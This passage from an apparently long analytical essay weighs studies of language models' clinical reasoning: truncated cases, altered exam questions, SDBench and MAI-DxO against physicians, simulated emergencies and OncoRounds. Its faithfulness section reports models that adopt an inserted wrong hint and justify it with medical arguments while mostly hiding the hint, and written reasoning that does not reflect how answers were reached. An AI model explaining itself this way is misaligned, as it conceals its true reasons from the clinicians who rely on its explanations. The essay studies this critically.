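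Some of the early successes are plainly guesses. After the words "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this", GPT-5's first choice was the correct diagnosis, anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain caused by the patient's own antibodies. Nobody can diagnose a brain disease from an age and a sex, so GPT-5 was presumably relying on patterns in published cases about young women. Another success was less like a guess. After the words "severe left ventricular dysfunction with an apical aneurysm", which describe a weak heart with a bulge at its tip, GPT-5 ranked Chagas disease second, as a cardiologist might, because this infection can cause that damage.

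At least one success looks like a grading error. A 70-year-old woman had a racing heart and fatigue, and GPT-5 listed an overactive thyroid and two heart rhythm disorders. The true diagnosis was a hole between the gullet and the sac around the heart, caused by an earlier procedure, yet PrecepTron gave the list full marks. The team calls this a borderline judgment. PrecepTron's 92% agreement with physicians on NEJM cases does not show how common such errors are, because it counts a 4 and a 5 as agreement, while this experiment counted only a 5 as success.

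GPT-5 needed even less of the case to score well on the other tasks. It reached at least 80% of the maximum score on four of five management questions within the first 50 tokens of the case, and on three of them within 10. For one question, the only case text it received was "A 50 year-old woman with alcoholic cirrh". The question itself disclosed most of the problem by asking whether to drain fluid from her abdomen and chest.

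Answers to all four diagnostic vignettes in the experiment also passed 80% of the marks within 50 tokens, sometimes without the right diagnosis. One patient, a 61-year-old woman with fever, eye pain and sudden pain in her hand, had an infected heart valve, which was not among GPT-5's three suggestions. GPT-5 still earned at least 80% because the rubric also rewards evidence for and against each candidate and sensible next steps. A high score on these vignettes, including o1-preview's median of 97%, may partly come from setting out the answer in the right way.

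These results show that some tests give high marks to a solver who has seen only part of a case. They don't show that GPT-5 ignores the rest when it has the whole text. The team suggests that models match a few early details to a typical patient, and adds that pattern recognition is a legitimate part of clinical reasoning. These tests don't measure whether a model revises its first impression as new facts arrive.

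The partial-text test included GPT-5 and Gemma-4-31B, a smaller open model, but no physicians. An internist who has read the NEJM conferences for 20 years might also guess many of the diagnoses from the first sentence. Until someone tests this, the 42% may reflect how easy the cases are to guess as much as the model's ability.

### Changing the question but not the medicine

Exam scores are now so high that they no longer separate the best models. GPT-5 answered 95.84% of MedQA's licensing questions correctly, according to *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026). *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four leading models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on the Japanese medical licensing exam. One way to find out what such scores mean is to change the questions slightly.

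Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". Suppose a question about the feverish woman asks for the best next test, and the correct option is an ultrasound of the heart. The altered version replaces that option, so the solver has to see that every remaining test is wrong. A clinician checked the new questions and kept the 68 for which "none" was the right answer.

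All six models did worse. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%. The other four models each answered 18 to 26 fewer of the 68 questions correctly. Llama 3.3 fell furthest, from 81% to 43%.

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar answer patterns. The size of the drop in scores supports this conclusion, since the medical facts had not changed. But the task had changed, because a solver can often recognize a right answer without being able to rule out every wrong one. Exam questions also tend to ask for the best option, and when that option is removed, the second best may look good enough. People would probably score lower too, though the study had no human comparison group. Scores fell least for the two reasoning models, which fits the idea that reasoning training helps. All six models date from early 2025 or earlier.

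Ajmal and colleagues removed information from the cases instead of removing answer options. Clinicians ranked the clues in 40 published cases of rare disease by how strongly they pointed to the diagnosis. The researchers wrote five versions of each case, from the full text to one with the main clues deleted or made vague. GPT-4o-mini correctly diagnosed 95.0% of the full cases but only 32.5% of the versions with the least information. HuatuoGPT-o1 fell from 77.5% to 22.5%.

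This drop is weak evidence against reasoning, because a good doctor should also fail without the decisive clues. If anything, it shows that the models had been using the clues. It is more worrying that GPT-4o-mini's explanations remained clear and orderly when its diagnosis was wrong. On the cases with the least information, the panel still gave it 0.88 out of 1 for communication, against 0.45 for diagnostic precision. A reader could not have told from the style that there was too little evidence for a diagnosis.

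GPT-5's success from 40 words does not necessarily contradict this, because the two experiments removed different information. The opening of an NEJM case usually includes the patient's age, sex and main complaint, whereas Ajmal and colleagues deliberately removed whatever gave the diagnosis away. The models also differed greatly. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024 and HuatuoGPT-o1 is smaller still, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would do. The panel of four included two senior interns who had not yet qualified, and no doctor tried to solve the stripped cases.

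### Cases published after training

A model cannot have memorized a case published after its training ended. In *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test from 1,407 case reports published in the first half of 2025, and they plan to replace the set every six months. Each report becomes three to six multiple-choice questions with ten options each. The questions follow the patient from the first assessment through diagnosis to treatment and follow-up, and each one adds new facts. A model gets credit for a case only if it answers every question correctly.

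The best of 26 models answered every question correctly in 35.7% of the cases. This strict scoring rule understates how well the models do on individual questions. With an average of 4.7 questions per case, a model that got 80% of questions right, with random errors, would complete only about 35% of cases. About two in five questions also require reading an image or table, so some failures come from misreading these rather than from poor reasoning.

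The comparison over time is more informative about memory. GPT-5 scored 45.0% on older cases and almost 10 points lower on cases published after its training text ended. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to questions the models had already seen and partly to changes in medical knowledge. Their data cannot separate the two causes, and either would matter in a hospital. The drop is larger than o1-preview's 6-point difference between older and newer NEJM conferences, which could easily have been due to chance. But GPT-5 kept most of its score on the newer cases, so memory cannot be the main reason for its performance.

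Wang and colleagues also gave 100 of the cases to physicians. Chief physicians, the most senior grade, did best. GPT-5 and o3 narrowly beat attending physicians, and every other model did worse than the attending physicians. The test may have favored o3 because o3 also wrote the questions, criticized the drafts and screened them before 239 physicians checked the result.

Scoring every stage of a case can also reveal weaknesses that scoring only the final diagnosis would miss. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) summarizes a study in which Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested 21 models this way. According to Technology Networks' *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant facts, but all did poorly at earlier steps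 such as listing possible diagnoses.

### Diagnosis and justification on real patients

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), in which Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues gave ten models the records of real inpatients at a Johannesburg hospital, including notes, laboratory results, scans and radiologists' reports. For 300 of these patients, pairs of senior specialists agreed on a diagnosis and explained their reasoning. Three of the ten models then scored every answer, including their own, from 1 to 5 for diagnosis, list of alternatives, clinical reasoning and safety. None of the three systematically favored its own answers. All ten models scored higher on average than the diagnoses that doctors on the wards had recorded.

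Across 3,033 answers, the scores for diagnosis and reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.85, where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical order. The two scores never differed by three points or more. Bassett and colleagues argue that this rules out superficial pattern matching, because a model that had merely guessed well would often have given a correct diagnosis with a poor justification.

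The same jury gave both scores, which could explain much of the correlation. A juror who sees that the diagnosis is wrong may mark down the reasoning that led to it. The jury's agreement with human specialists gives some reason to suspect this. On the answers that both had scored, the jury's marks correlated with the specialists' at 0.68 for diagnosis and 0.66 for reasoning. The jury's own diagnosis and reasoning marks correlated more closely with each other, at 0.85. Averaging three jurors removes noise, which may explain part of the difference, but the models probably don't account for all of the 0.85.

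The jury also never saw the patients' records, so it could not check whether a justification fitted the patient. Bassett and colleagues write in one place that reasoning had to match the specialists' reasoning to score well, but in another that the jury had no access to that reasoning, so it is unclear what the jury was given. A cleaner test would have one group of graders score the diagnoses and another group, not shown the final diagnosis, score the justifications against the record.

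Even a correlation free of these problems would not show that the scores measure reasoning. A model that recognized a typical pattern, named the disease and then wrote out the textbook argument for it would produce the same correlation, because it would score well on both measures when its diagnosis was right and badly on both when it was wrong.

An accident in the same study is better evidence that the models used what they read. The researchers first supplied the radiology reports as images too small for a person to read. When they repeated the test with legible reports, most models' scores rose, by about 6% on average, although Claude 4.1 Opus did not improve. The models had the scans both times. Their answers therefore depended on facts in the record, though in this case those facts were another doctor's conclusions.

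The answer key was also uncertain. Bassett and colleagues asked their most senior specialists to look again at the 20 patients on whom the models and the original panels disagreed most. Against these new diagnoses, nine of the ten models scored higher than the original panels. The 20 patients were not a random sample, and the senior specialists could see the answers from both the models and the panels, but some of the models' apparent errors were probably errors in the answer key.

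### Written reasons and the process that produced the answer

Even if a model's answer depends on the facts of the case, its written reasoning may not show how it reached that answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and plausible if it merely convinces the reader. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) notes that a medical model may answer correctly while citing facts that had no influence on its answer.

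The reasoning a language model writes can differ from the calculation that produces its answer. The model writes one token at a time, and each token comes from a very large calculation that the reader never sees. The steps already written feed into the next calculation, so they can affect the answer. But the answer may in effect be fixed before the model writes the first step, in which case the steps don't change it. Training rewards steps that end in a right answer, whether or not they describe the calculation.

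Since a reader cannot tell the difference from the text, researchers have to interfere with the text and watch what happens to the answer.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* with GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. They removed one stated step at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed, and removing a step corrected a wrong answer more often than it made a right answer wrong. This is suggestive but not decisive, because exam questions often contain several clues that point the same way. If the feverish woman's record mentioned her valve, a new heart murmur and bacteria in her blood, deleting any one of them would not change a good doctor's diagnosis either.

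In another experiment, they added a line to each question that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. Following a hint may be reasonable if the user seems to know the answer, but giving a medical argument for the hinted option without mentioning the hint conceals the real reason for the choice.

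Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the questions. In one, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", but the model still discussed the acute form in its written steps and answered with the same drug. In 72.9% of such edits, across the models whose reasoning they could read, neither the written reasoning nor the answer reflected the change. Corrupting the written steps also left accuracy unchanged.

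Two clinicians judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of the edited questions they checked, so the unchanged answers were usually not mistakes. The error was in the reasoning, which described a different patient from the one in the question. Most of the 14 models were small or old, and the researchers could not see the reasoning of the three commercial ones. Not every model shows this pattern. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that Grok-4 in its reasoning mode relied on 48% of its steps when it answered MedQA questions, far more than on other kinds of task.

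Ajmal and colleagues found that in 68.6% of GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers, the right diagnosis appeared in the written reasoning but not in the final answer. They took this as a sign that the model often had the knowledge but failed to commit to it. However, a good differential diagnosis mentions several diseases, so in some of these cases the model may have considered the right one and chosen another, as doctors also do.

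A model that gives an unfaithful explanation may still have reasoned about the case, weighing the evidence well in calculations that its text does not describe. But while a doctor can check whether the model's argument for early antibiotics is sound, they cannot assume that the same considerations will determine its advice on the next patient.

### The same problem in doctors

Doctors' explanations are not a reliable record of their thinking either. The nurses who could spot infected newborns without knowing how they did it are an extreme case. Researchers still often study clinical judgment by asking people to describe it. In *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values*, family doctors talked aloud as they decided whether to prescribe, and the researchers counted which facts they mentioned. *What Do Physicians Believe About the Way Decisions Are Made?* relies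 on physicians' reports of how they decide. Both methods record stated reasoning, which may include a fact that made no difference or leave out one that did.

Another method resembles the experiments on models. Researchers write a set of vignettes, vary the facts systematically and work out from a doctor's answers which facts influenced them. This produces a simple formula that predicts the doctor's judgments. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a protocol for a study of this kind, cautions that the formula shows which facts affected the decision but not necessarily what the doctor was thinking.

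Some expert clinicians would fail a test of reasoning that required faithful explanations. A fairer comparison would give doctors and models the same altered cases, which few of the experiments described here have done. This is easier with models, because researchers can show a model the same patient's record a hundred times in separate conversations, with no memory carried between them. A doctor who sees the feverish woman's record a second time will notice that the artificial valve has disappeared.

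## Can models decide what to ask and test next?

A vignette about the feverish woman would mention her artificial valve in its first sentence. In the emergency department she might not mention it, because she had the operation years ago and has come in about her back. The doctor would learn of the valve only by asking about past operations or noticing the scar. Most tests of language models skip this step by giving the model facts that someone else has already collected. In sequential diagnosis, the solver starts with little information and must choose each question and test, then decide when to stop.

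### What a test is worth

A test is worth ordering if its result could change what the doctor believes or does. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the woman has either an infected heart valve or a kidney infection, but not both. From her first few words, the doctor estimates a 30% chance of an infected valve and a 70% chance of a kidney infection. All the figures in this example are invented.

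Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising these chances. The odds after a finding equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how common the finding is in one disease divided by how common it is in the other. The woman's starting odds of an infected valve are 3 to 7. Suppose an ultrasound scan shows a growth on the valve in 90% of patients with an infected valve and, mistakenly, in 5% of those with a kidney infection. The likelihood ratio is 18, so a growth moves the odds to 54 to 7, a probability of 89%. A blood test for inflammation is high in 95% of both groups, so its ratio is 1 and a high result doesn't change the odds.

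| Finding | How often with an infected valve | How often with a kidney infection | Chance of infected valve if present | Chance of infected valve if absent | Chance of then naming the right disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High inflammation marker | 95% | 95% | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Pain on passing urine | 10% | 70% | 6% | 56% | 76% |
| Growth on the valve | 90% | 5% | 89% | 4% | 93.5% |

The last column assumes the doctor names whichever disease is more likely given the test result. With no test, the doctor would name a kidney infection and be right 70% of the time, so the inflammation marker adds nothing here, although it is almost always abnormal.

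The question about urine adds only six points, but it is free and takes seconds, so it makes sense to ask it before ordering the scan. If the woman has no pain, the chance of an infected valve rises to 56% and the scan becomes urgent. If she does have pain, the chance falls to 6%, but the doctor may still want the scan because an untreated valve infection is usually fatal. The best next step depends on the last answer and on how bad each mistake would be.

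Real diagnosis is harder mainly because the doctor has to come up with the hypotheses. If the woman has a spinal infection, this arithmetic won't reveal it, because it compares only two other hypotheses.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) traces programs that reason with probabilities in this way to a 1968 program for kidney disease, followed by others for pathology and trauma. Some reached expert level in their own field, but they didn't spread because experts had to supply detailed probabilities linking findings to diseases. A language model doesn't need to be given these probabilities because it has learned rough versions of the relationships from text, but its explicit estimates may still be poor. When Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview for probabilities, it did little better than GPT-4.

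Early attempts to make language models gather their own information went badly. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested models derived from Llama 2, which is now several generations old, on the records of 2,400 hospital patients, each with one of four common abdominal conditions such as appendicitis. The models did worse than physicians even when they received all the information, and worse still when they had to request it.

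### A benchmark that hides the case

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench, from 304 consecutive NEJM case conferences published between 2017 and 2025. The solver, a person or a model, first sees two or three sentences about the patient. One case begins with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever, failing lungs and an unusually high proportion of red cells in his blood. At each turn the solver can ask about the history or examination, order specific tests, or commit to a single diagnosis, which ends the case.

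A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full published case, including the answer, and releases a finding only when the solver asks for it. Physicians devised its rules. It refuses vague requests, offers no interpretation, and reveals a decisive result only if the solver orders the exact test for it. If the feverish woman were one of the cases, "Tell me everything about her past" would probably be refused, while "Has she ever had heart surgery?" would reveal the valve.

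Another model, the judge, scores the solver's diagnosis against the published one from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. A 4 means the core disease is right and a detail is missing, but treatment would be much the same. "Infected heart valve" without the name of the bacterium could therefore pass. When physicians graded 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with the judge's grade on only five, and in four of those they thought it was too strict.

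The benchmark also estimates the cost of reaching each diagnosis. Each run of questions counts as one $300 visit, which ends when the solver orders a test. Software matches each test to a US billing code and takes the price from a large health system's 2023 price list. The total is a rough proxy for all the drawbacks of needless testing. Without it, a solver could order every available test without penalty.

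### Five roles for one model

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is a set of instructions that makes one existing language model play the roles of five doctors who discuss each step.

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses, with a probability for each, and revises it after every finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best separate those diagnoses. For the feverish woman, it should prefer the scan to the inflammation marker.
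- Dr. Challenger argues against the leading diagnosis, points to facts that don't fit, and proposes tests that could prove it wrong.
- Dr. Stewardship looks for cheaper tests that would be equally informative and vetoes expensive ones that would add little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After the discussion, the system asks questions, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. One version tracks the total cost and can cancel tests after checking the price. The most accurate version in the preprint runs several panels independently, and a final panel chooses among their answers. Its cost includes every test that any panel ordered.

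*Science* published the study in October 2026. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of that version, describes a patient who for months had been falling, bruising easily, bleeding from the gums and losing teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO, also running GPT-5, linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit. It identified scurvy as a possible cause and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed the diagnosis.

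In a similar example from the preprint, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3, working alone, settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and reached the wrong answer at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered early on that he might have swallowed something in the hospital, asked him, and reached the diagnosis for $795. The researchers chose both examples, so the examples show how the roles can help but not how often they do.

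### From 20% to 36%

Microsoft first announced that its system was four times as accurate as physicians. The *Science* paper reports a smaller ratio because the comparison changed. The table lists average costs per case, and its *Science* figures come from 凤凰网.

| Version | Solver | Correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| Preprint | GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
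| Preprint | o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Preprint | MAI-DxO with a budget, on o3 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Preprint | MAI-DxO with no budget, on o3 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Preprint | MAI-DxO with several panels, on o3 | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| *Science* | Physicians without references | 22% | – |
| *Science* | Physicians with references | 36% | $4,725 |
| *Science* | GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| *Science* | MAI-DxO on GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
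| *Science* | MAI-DxO with a budget, on GPT-5 | 80.9% | $2,241 |

The system did not get worse between the two versions. The preprint's 85.5% came from its most expensive setup. Judging by its cost, the 83.2% result seems to have come from a single panel, which had scored 81.9% with the older model.

The physicians' score rose because some of them could now look things up. In the preprint, the 21 physicians could not use search engines or other references, partly because they might have found the published cases online. In the *Science* version, one group could use textbooks and online references, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). References raised the score by about 14 points, closing a little under a quarter of the gap between physicians and the machine and leaving a difference of 47 points.

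Little of the accuracy in the table comes from the five roles. GPT-5 alone reached 78.9%, and the roles added 4.3 points. They also reduced the cost by about 35%, and by more with a budget. In the preprint, the roles helped weaker models much more, and the average gain across models was 11 points.

Some of the models' success could come from having seen the cases in training, since many of the cases are older than the models. To test this, the Microsoft team set aside the 56 newest cases until the system was finished. Most of these were published after the models' training text ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the rest. The physicians saw only these 56 cases, while the preprint's headline scores for the models cover all 304. This difference did not favor the models, which tended to do better on the 56.

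The opening sentences cannot explain the success either. Given about the first 40 words of recent NEJM cases, GPT-5 ranked the right disease first in only 12% of them. SDBench accepts one diagnosis rather than a list of ten, so a solver that gets about 80% right must be obtaining useful facts and using them.

### Rare cases and lone generalists

Critics of the preprint thought the test favored the machine. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether the system could identify only rare diseases and would fail to recognize common ones. The worry is fair, because family doctors spend most of their day on common illnesses.

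The *Science* version partly answers this with 325 cases from emergency patients, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe these cases on the benchmark's website, *SDBench*, as drawn from anonymized hospital records and closer in form to discharge summaries. The physicians scored more than twice as high as they had unaided on the NEJM cases, as one would expect on more ordinary cases, but MAI-DxO still scored well above them.

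Neither set of cases is known to include people with nothing seriously wrong. According to the preprint, all its NEJM patients were ill, so it could not measure how often the system would find a disease in a healthy person. The added cases may not fill this gap, because their records resemble discharge summaries and so presumably come from hospitalized patients. In a clinic, most people with back pain have a strained back, and a system that has only handled sick patients might send many of them for scans. Results for people without serious illness are probably the most important missing evidence about the system's choice of tests.

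The physicians also worked far outside their usual practice. Of the 21 in the preprint, 17 were in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They averaged 11.8 minutes per case, and the best solved 41%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) object in *AI vs doctors* that doctors normally have textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues, and that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions. A family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would refer the patient to an oncologist and would not be expected to name the subtype.

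Nori and colleagues accept most of this. They write that no single doctor could master the full range of these cases, and ask whether the right comparison is one physician or a whole hospital team. The *Science* version added references but no specialists or teams. Its result therefore compares the system with generalists working alone, as many doctors do in remote or poorly staffed places. It does not show how the system compares with a good hospital.

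### Invented results

The most unusual objection concerns tests that the real patient never had. The gatekeeper originally answered requests for these tests with "Not available", which suggested to solvers that they were on the wrong track and discouraged reasonable lines of inquiry. It now invents a realistic result that fits the case, without indicating that the result is invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, including both real and invented results. They flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

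The review is good evidence against leaks, but it doesn't show whether invented results are as confusing as real ones. Real scans often show harmless oddities that mislead doctors. The gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis and must keep its results consistent with the case, so the results it invents may be less misleading than real ones. Extra testing would then help more reliably in SDBench than in a hospital, which would favor the solvers that order the most tests. GPT-5 alone spent nearly twice as much per case as the physicians who had references.

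The solver also gets its answers from the gatekeeper in clinical language, not from a patient, so it doesn't have to interpret what a frightened person means by "funny turns". Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly.

### A patient who gets worse while the solver thinks

Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* that SDBench has no penalty for delay, that its patients neither improve nor decline, and that every test result is ready by the next turn. By contrast, the feverish woman's blood culture takes a day or more, and she may deteriorate while her doctor waits for the result.

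Meincke and colleagues therefore tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in BodyInteract, a commercial simulation used to train medical students. A three-dimensional patient responds to questions, tests and treatment, and gets worse if nobody acts. Time keeps passing in the simulation while the model generates its next decision. The model received screenshots, breathing sounds and scans, and chose actions from the same menus as human players. It played each of four cases 60 times because its choices varied from run to run. Meincke and colleagues compared it with 14,691 student runs and with one emergency physician, who played each case once.

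The simplest case was a woman with diabetes who became unwell at home with low blood sugar. The model stabilized her in all 60 runs, while the students did so in 94.9% of theirs. The model took 177 seconds on average, compared with 285 for the students and 263 for the expert. It used nearly 13 steps to the expert's six, mostly because it collected more information before treating her.

The other three cases were pneumonia, stroke and heart failure in an emergency room. They varied in difficulty, with student success rates of 94% for the stroke, 78% for the pneumonia and 52% for the heart failure. Meincke and colleagues found that, across the cases, the model did as well as or better than the students on case completion, time and diagnostic accuracy. It talked to the patient less than the students or the expert.

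They also recorded how the model's beliefs changed as it worked. It ordered the most informative tests early, and its beliefs moved less with each later result, as they should when the best tests come first. Its confidence was roughly calibrated, so diagnoses it rated 80% likely were right about 80% of the time. These findings relate more closely to the reasoning in the ultrasound example than a high score alone would. Researchers use script concordance tests to study a separate question, whether a model shifts its beliefs by the right amount after any one finding.

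The comparison has several weaknesses. Players choose tests from a menu, so they don't have to recall which ones are available, and at the end of the low blood sugar case they pick the diagnosis from four choices. The student results came from anonymous accounts, and some users may not have taken the simulation seriously. All four cases are standard emergencies with well-known treatment, so the model had to follow a familiar routine in a sensible order and seldom had to think of an unexpected disease.

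### Where models stop asking

The strongest evidence that models are poor at seeking information comes from a study of blood cancer cases. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on OncoRounds, a set of 20 difficult cases that a hematologist wrote from scratch so that they could not be in any model's training data.

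Each case has three rounds: a first visit, the first week on a hospital ward, and the planning of long-term treatment. In each round the model can request one piece of information at a time, then gives a diagnosis, a list of alternative diagnoses and a treatment plan. New kinds of test become available in each later round. The final score averages the scores for the diagnosis, the alternatives and the plan across all rounds.

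Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the 32 models, at 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%. Models averaged 66.6% on the diagnosis, 58.8% on treatment and 43.6% on the alternatives, which were the weakest part for every model.

The models also requested less as the cases went on, obtaining about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third. By then they were making fewer than two requests on average, so they often missed genetic results that determine which treatment a patient should have. Models that obtained more of the information scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69.

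Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by a failure to seek information, and that more medical knowledge would not fix this. They compare the models to novice doctors, who stop searching once they have found one plausible explanation. The sharp drop in the third round supports their conclusion. The correlation is weaker evidence, because a better model may both ask more and interpret the answers better. Asking for everything is also not obviously good practice. OncoRounds doesn't charge for valid requests, whereas SDBench charges for each test.

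They also report that models rarely recovered from early mistakes. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 66% were still not fully correct by the third round, and of 307 that were right at first, 51% no longer were. But the standard for a correct answer rose between rounds. In one case, most models correctly identified a bone marrow disorder in the first round and recognized in the third that it had become acute leukemia, then lost credit for leaving out the full genetic classification. That omission matters because the classification affects treatment, but it is a different failing from sticking with a wrong diagnosis. The strongest models recovered well. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors, and Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight.

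The written reasoning was only a rough guide to accuracy. Models with better write-ups tended to score higher overall (correlation 0.56), but most write-ups looked good whether or not the answers were. The 17 models that showed their full working averaged 8.2 out of 10 for documented reasoning, and 91% of the write-ups reached the threshold for high quality. A model can give an orderly argument from the facts it has without ever requesting the test that would decide the case.

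No hematologist took the test, so nobody knows whether 68% is a poor score. Braitsch and colleagues suggest that the ceiling reflects a barrier that larger models will not overcome, but they also found that newer models did better. One set of scores isn't enough to tell whether models have reached such a barrier or are still improving.

The 21 models that Rao and colleagues tested had the same weakness in more ordinary cases. They were much better at making the final diagnosis than at listing the possibilities. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, the models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, worked through 29 standard cases in stages, and medical students scored each stage against the MSD Manual, a widely used reference.

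The models in this study did not choose what to ask or test, since each stage supplied the next facts regardless of their answers. The study is therefore evidence about one skill that choosing well requires, which is thinking of the possible diagnoses. A solver who has not thought of an infected valve has no reason to order a heart scan. The grading may exaggerate the models' weakness, because a sensible list of possibilities can differ from the one in a manual. Braitsch and colleagues give a similar warning about their own scores for alternatives, the most subjective part of their test.

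### Why the results differ

These four tests set different tasks.

| Test | Who picks the information | What earns credit | What limits the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDBench | Solver, in free text | One final diagnosis | Estimated cost |
| BodyInteract | Solver, from menus | A stable patient and the diagnosis | A 20-minute clock |
| OncoRounds | Solver, one item at a time | Diagnosis, alternatives and treatment | Too many invalid requests end the case |
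| Rao's staged cases | The case writer | Each stage of reasoning | Not applicable |

Differences in scoring explain much of the conflict. Recent models do well on all the tests that credit a single diagnosis, and worst where graders score the list of alternative diagnoses. SDBench does not score that list. The Microsoft result and Rao's can therefore both be right, but either alone would be misleading.

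This is puzzling because good tests are supposed to come from a good list of possible diagnoses. Unaided models may make up for a weak list by testing widely. GPT-5 spent $8,409 per case on its own, and when MAI-DxO made it keep an explicit list and justify each test, the cost fell by about a third while accuracy rose slightly. If this explanation is right, a weak list would mostly lead to unnecessary tests in SDBench, which doesn't limit testing, but could lead to missed results in OncoRounds, where models make requests one at a time over three rounds. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

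Model age explains most of the change since Hager's study and some of the gap within each test. On SDBench, o3 solved 78.6% of cases and GPT-4o solved 49.3%. The OncoRounds average includes several small models, so it understates what the best models can do. Model age does not explain the weak differentials, since Rao tested GPT-5 too.

Scores also depend on how specific the diagnosis must be. SDBench accepts a diagnosis if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the correct one, while OncoRounds gives full credit only for an exact match or an accepted synonym, which in the third round can mean a genetic subtype. A model might solve an NEJM case in SDBench but lose half the credit for an equally good answer to a comparable leukemia case in OncoRounds.

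Instructions may also make a difference. All the models in OncoRounds worked from one simple prompt, with nothing like Dr. Challenger to question an early conclusion. Braitsch and colleagues cite an experiment on deliberately misleading cases in which adding such a critic raised accuracy from 0% to 76%. OncoRounds can run systems of this kind, so someone could test both MAI-DxO and hematologists on the same 20 cases. If MAI-DxO requested the genetic results that the plain models skipped, their failure to ask would look like a result of how they were set up. If it skipped them too, the case for a deeper limit would be much stronger.

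## Can models weigh uncertain evidence when no single answer is right?

Once a result comes back, the doctor has to decide how much it matters. Suppose the feverish woman mentions that a dentist pulled one of her teeth three weeks ago. Dental work can release mouth bacteria into the blood, and these can settle on an artificial valve, so an infected valve is now somewhat more likely. But most people who have a tooth pulled stay well, and two good doctors could disagree about how much the extraction raises the chance of infection.

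Doctors could answer the question with Bayes' theorem if they knew how often a recent extraction precedes each disease. For most findings nobody has such figures, so medical educators compare students' judgments with those of experienced doctors.

### Marks for agreeing with a panel

The script concordance test examines how people weigh uncertain evidence. Each question gives a short case, a hypothesis and one new finding, and the examinee rates how the finding changes the hypothesis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). Some questions ask about a test or treatment instead of a diagnosis. A panel of experts answers the same questions beforehand. An answer's score is the number of panelists who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer.

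Suppose ten specialists judge how the news about the tooth affects the chance of an infected valve.

| Answer | Panelists who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 or −1, less likely | 0 | 0 |
| 0, no change | 1 | 0.17 |
| +1, somewhat more likely | 6 | 1 |
| +2, much more likely | 3 | 0.5 |

To get full marks, someone would have to pick the most popular answer every time, and the panelists themselves don't do that. A doctor whose judgment resembled the panel's would answer +1 six times in ten, +2 three times and 0 once, and would average 0.77 on this question. A score of 70% on such a test is therefore much better than 70% on a licensing exam.

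The test measures whether someone adjusts their judgment in the right direction and by about the right amount, and whether they leave it unchanged when a finding is irrelevant. Unlike many rubrics, it gives no extra credit for long answers.

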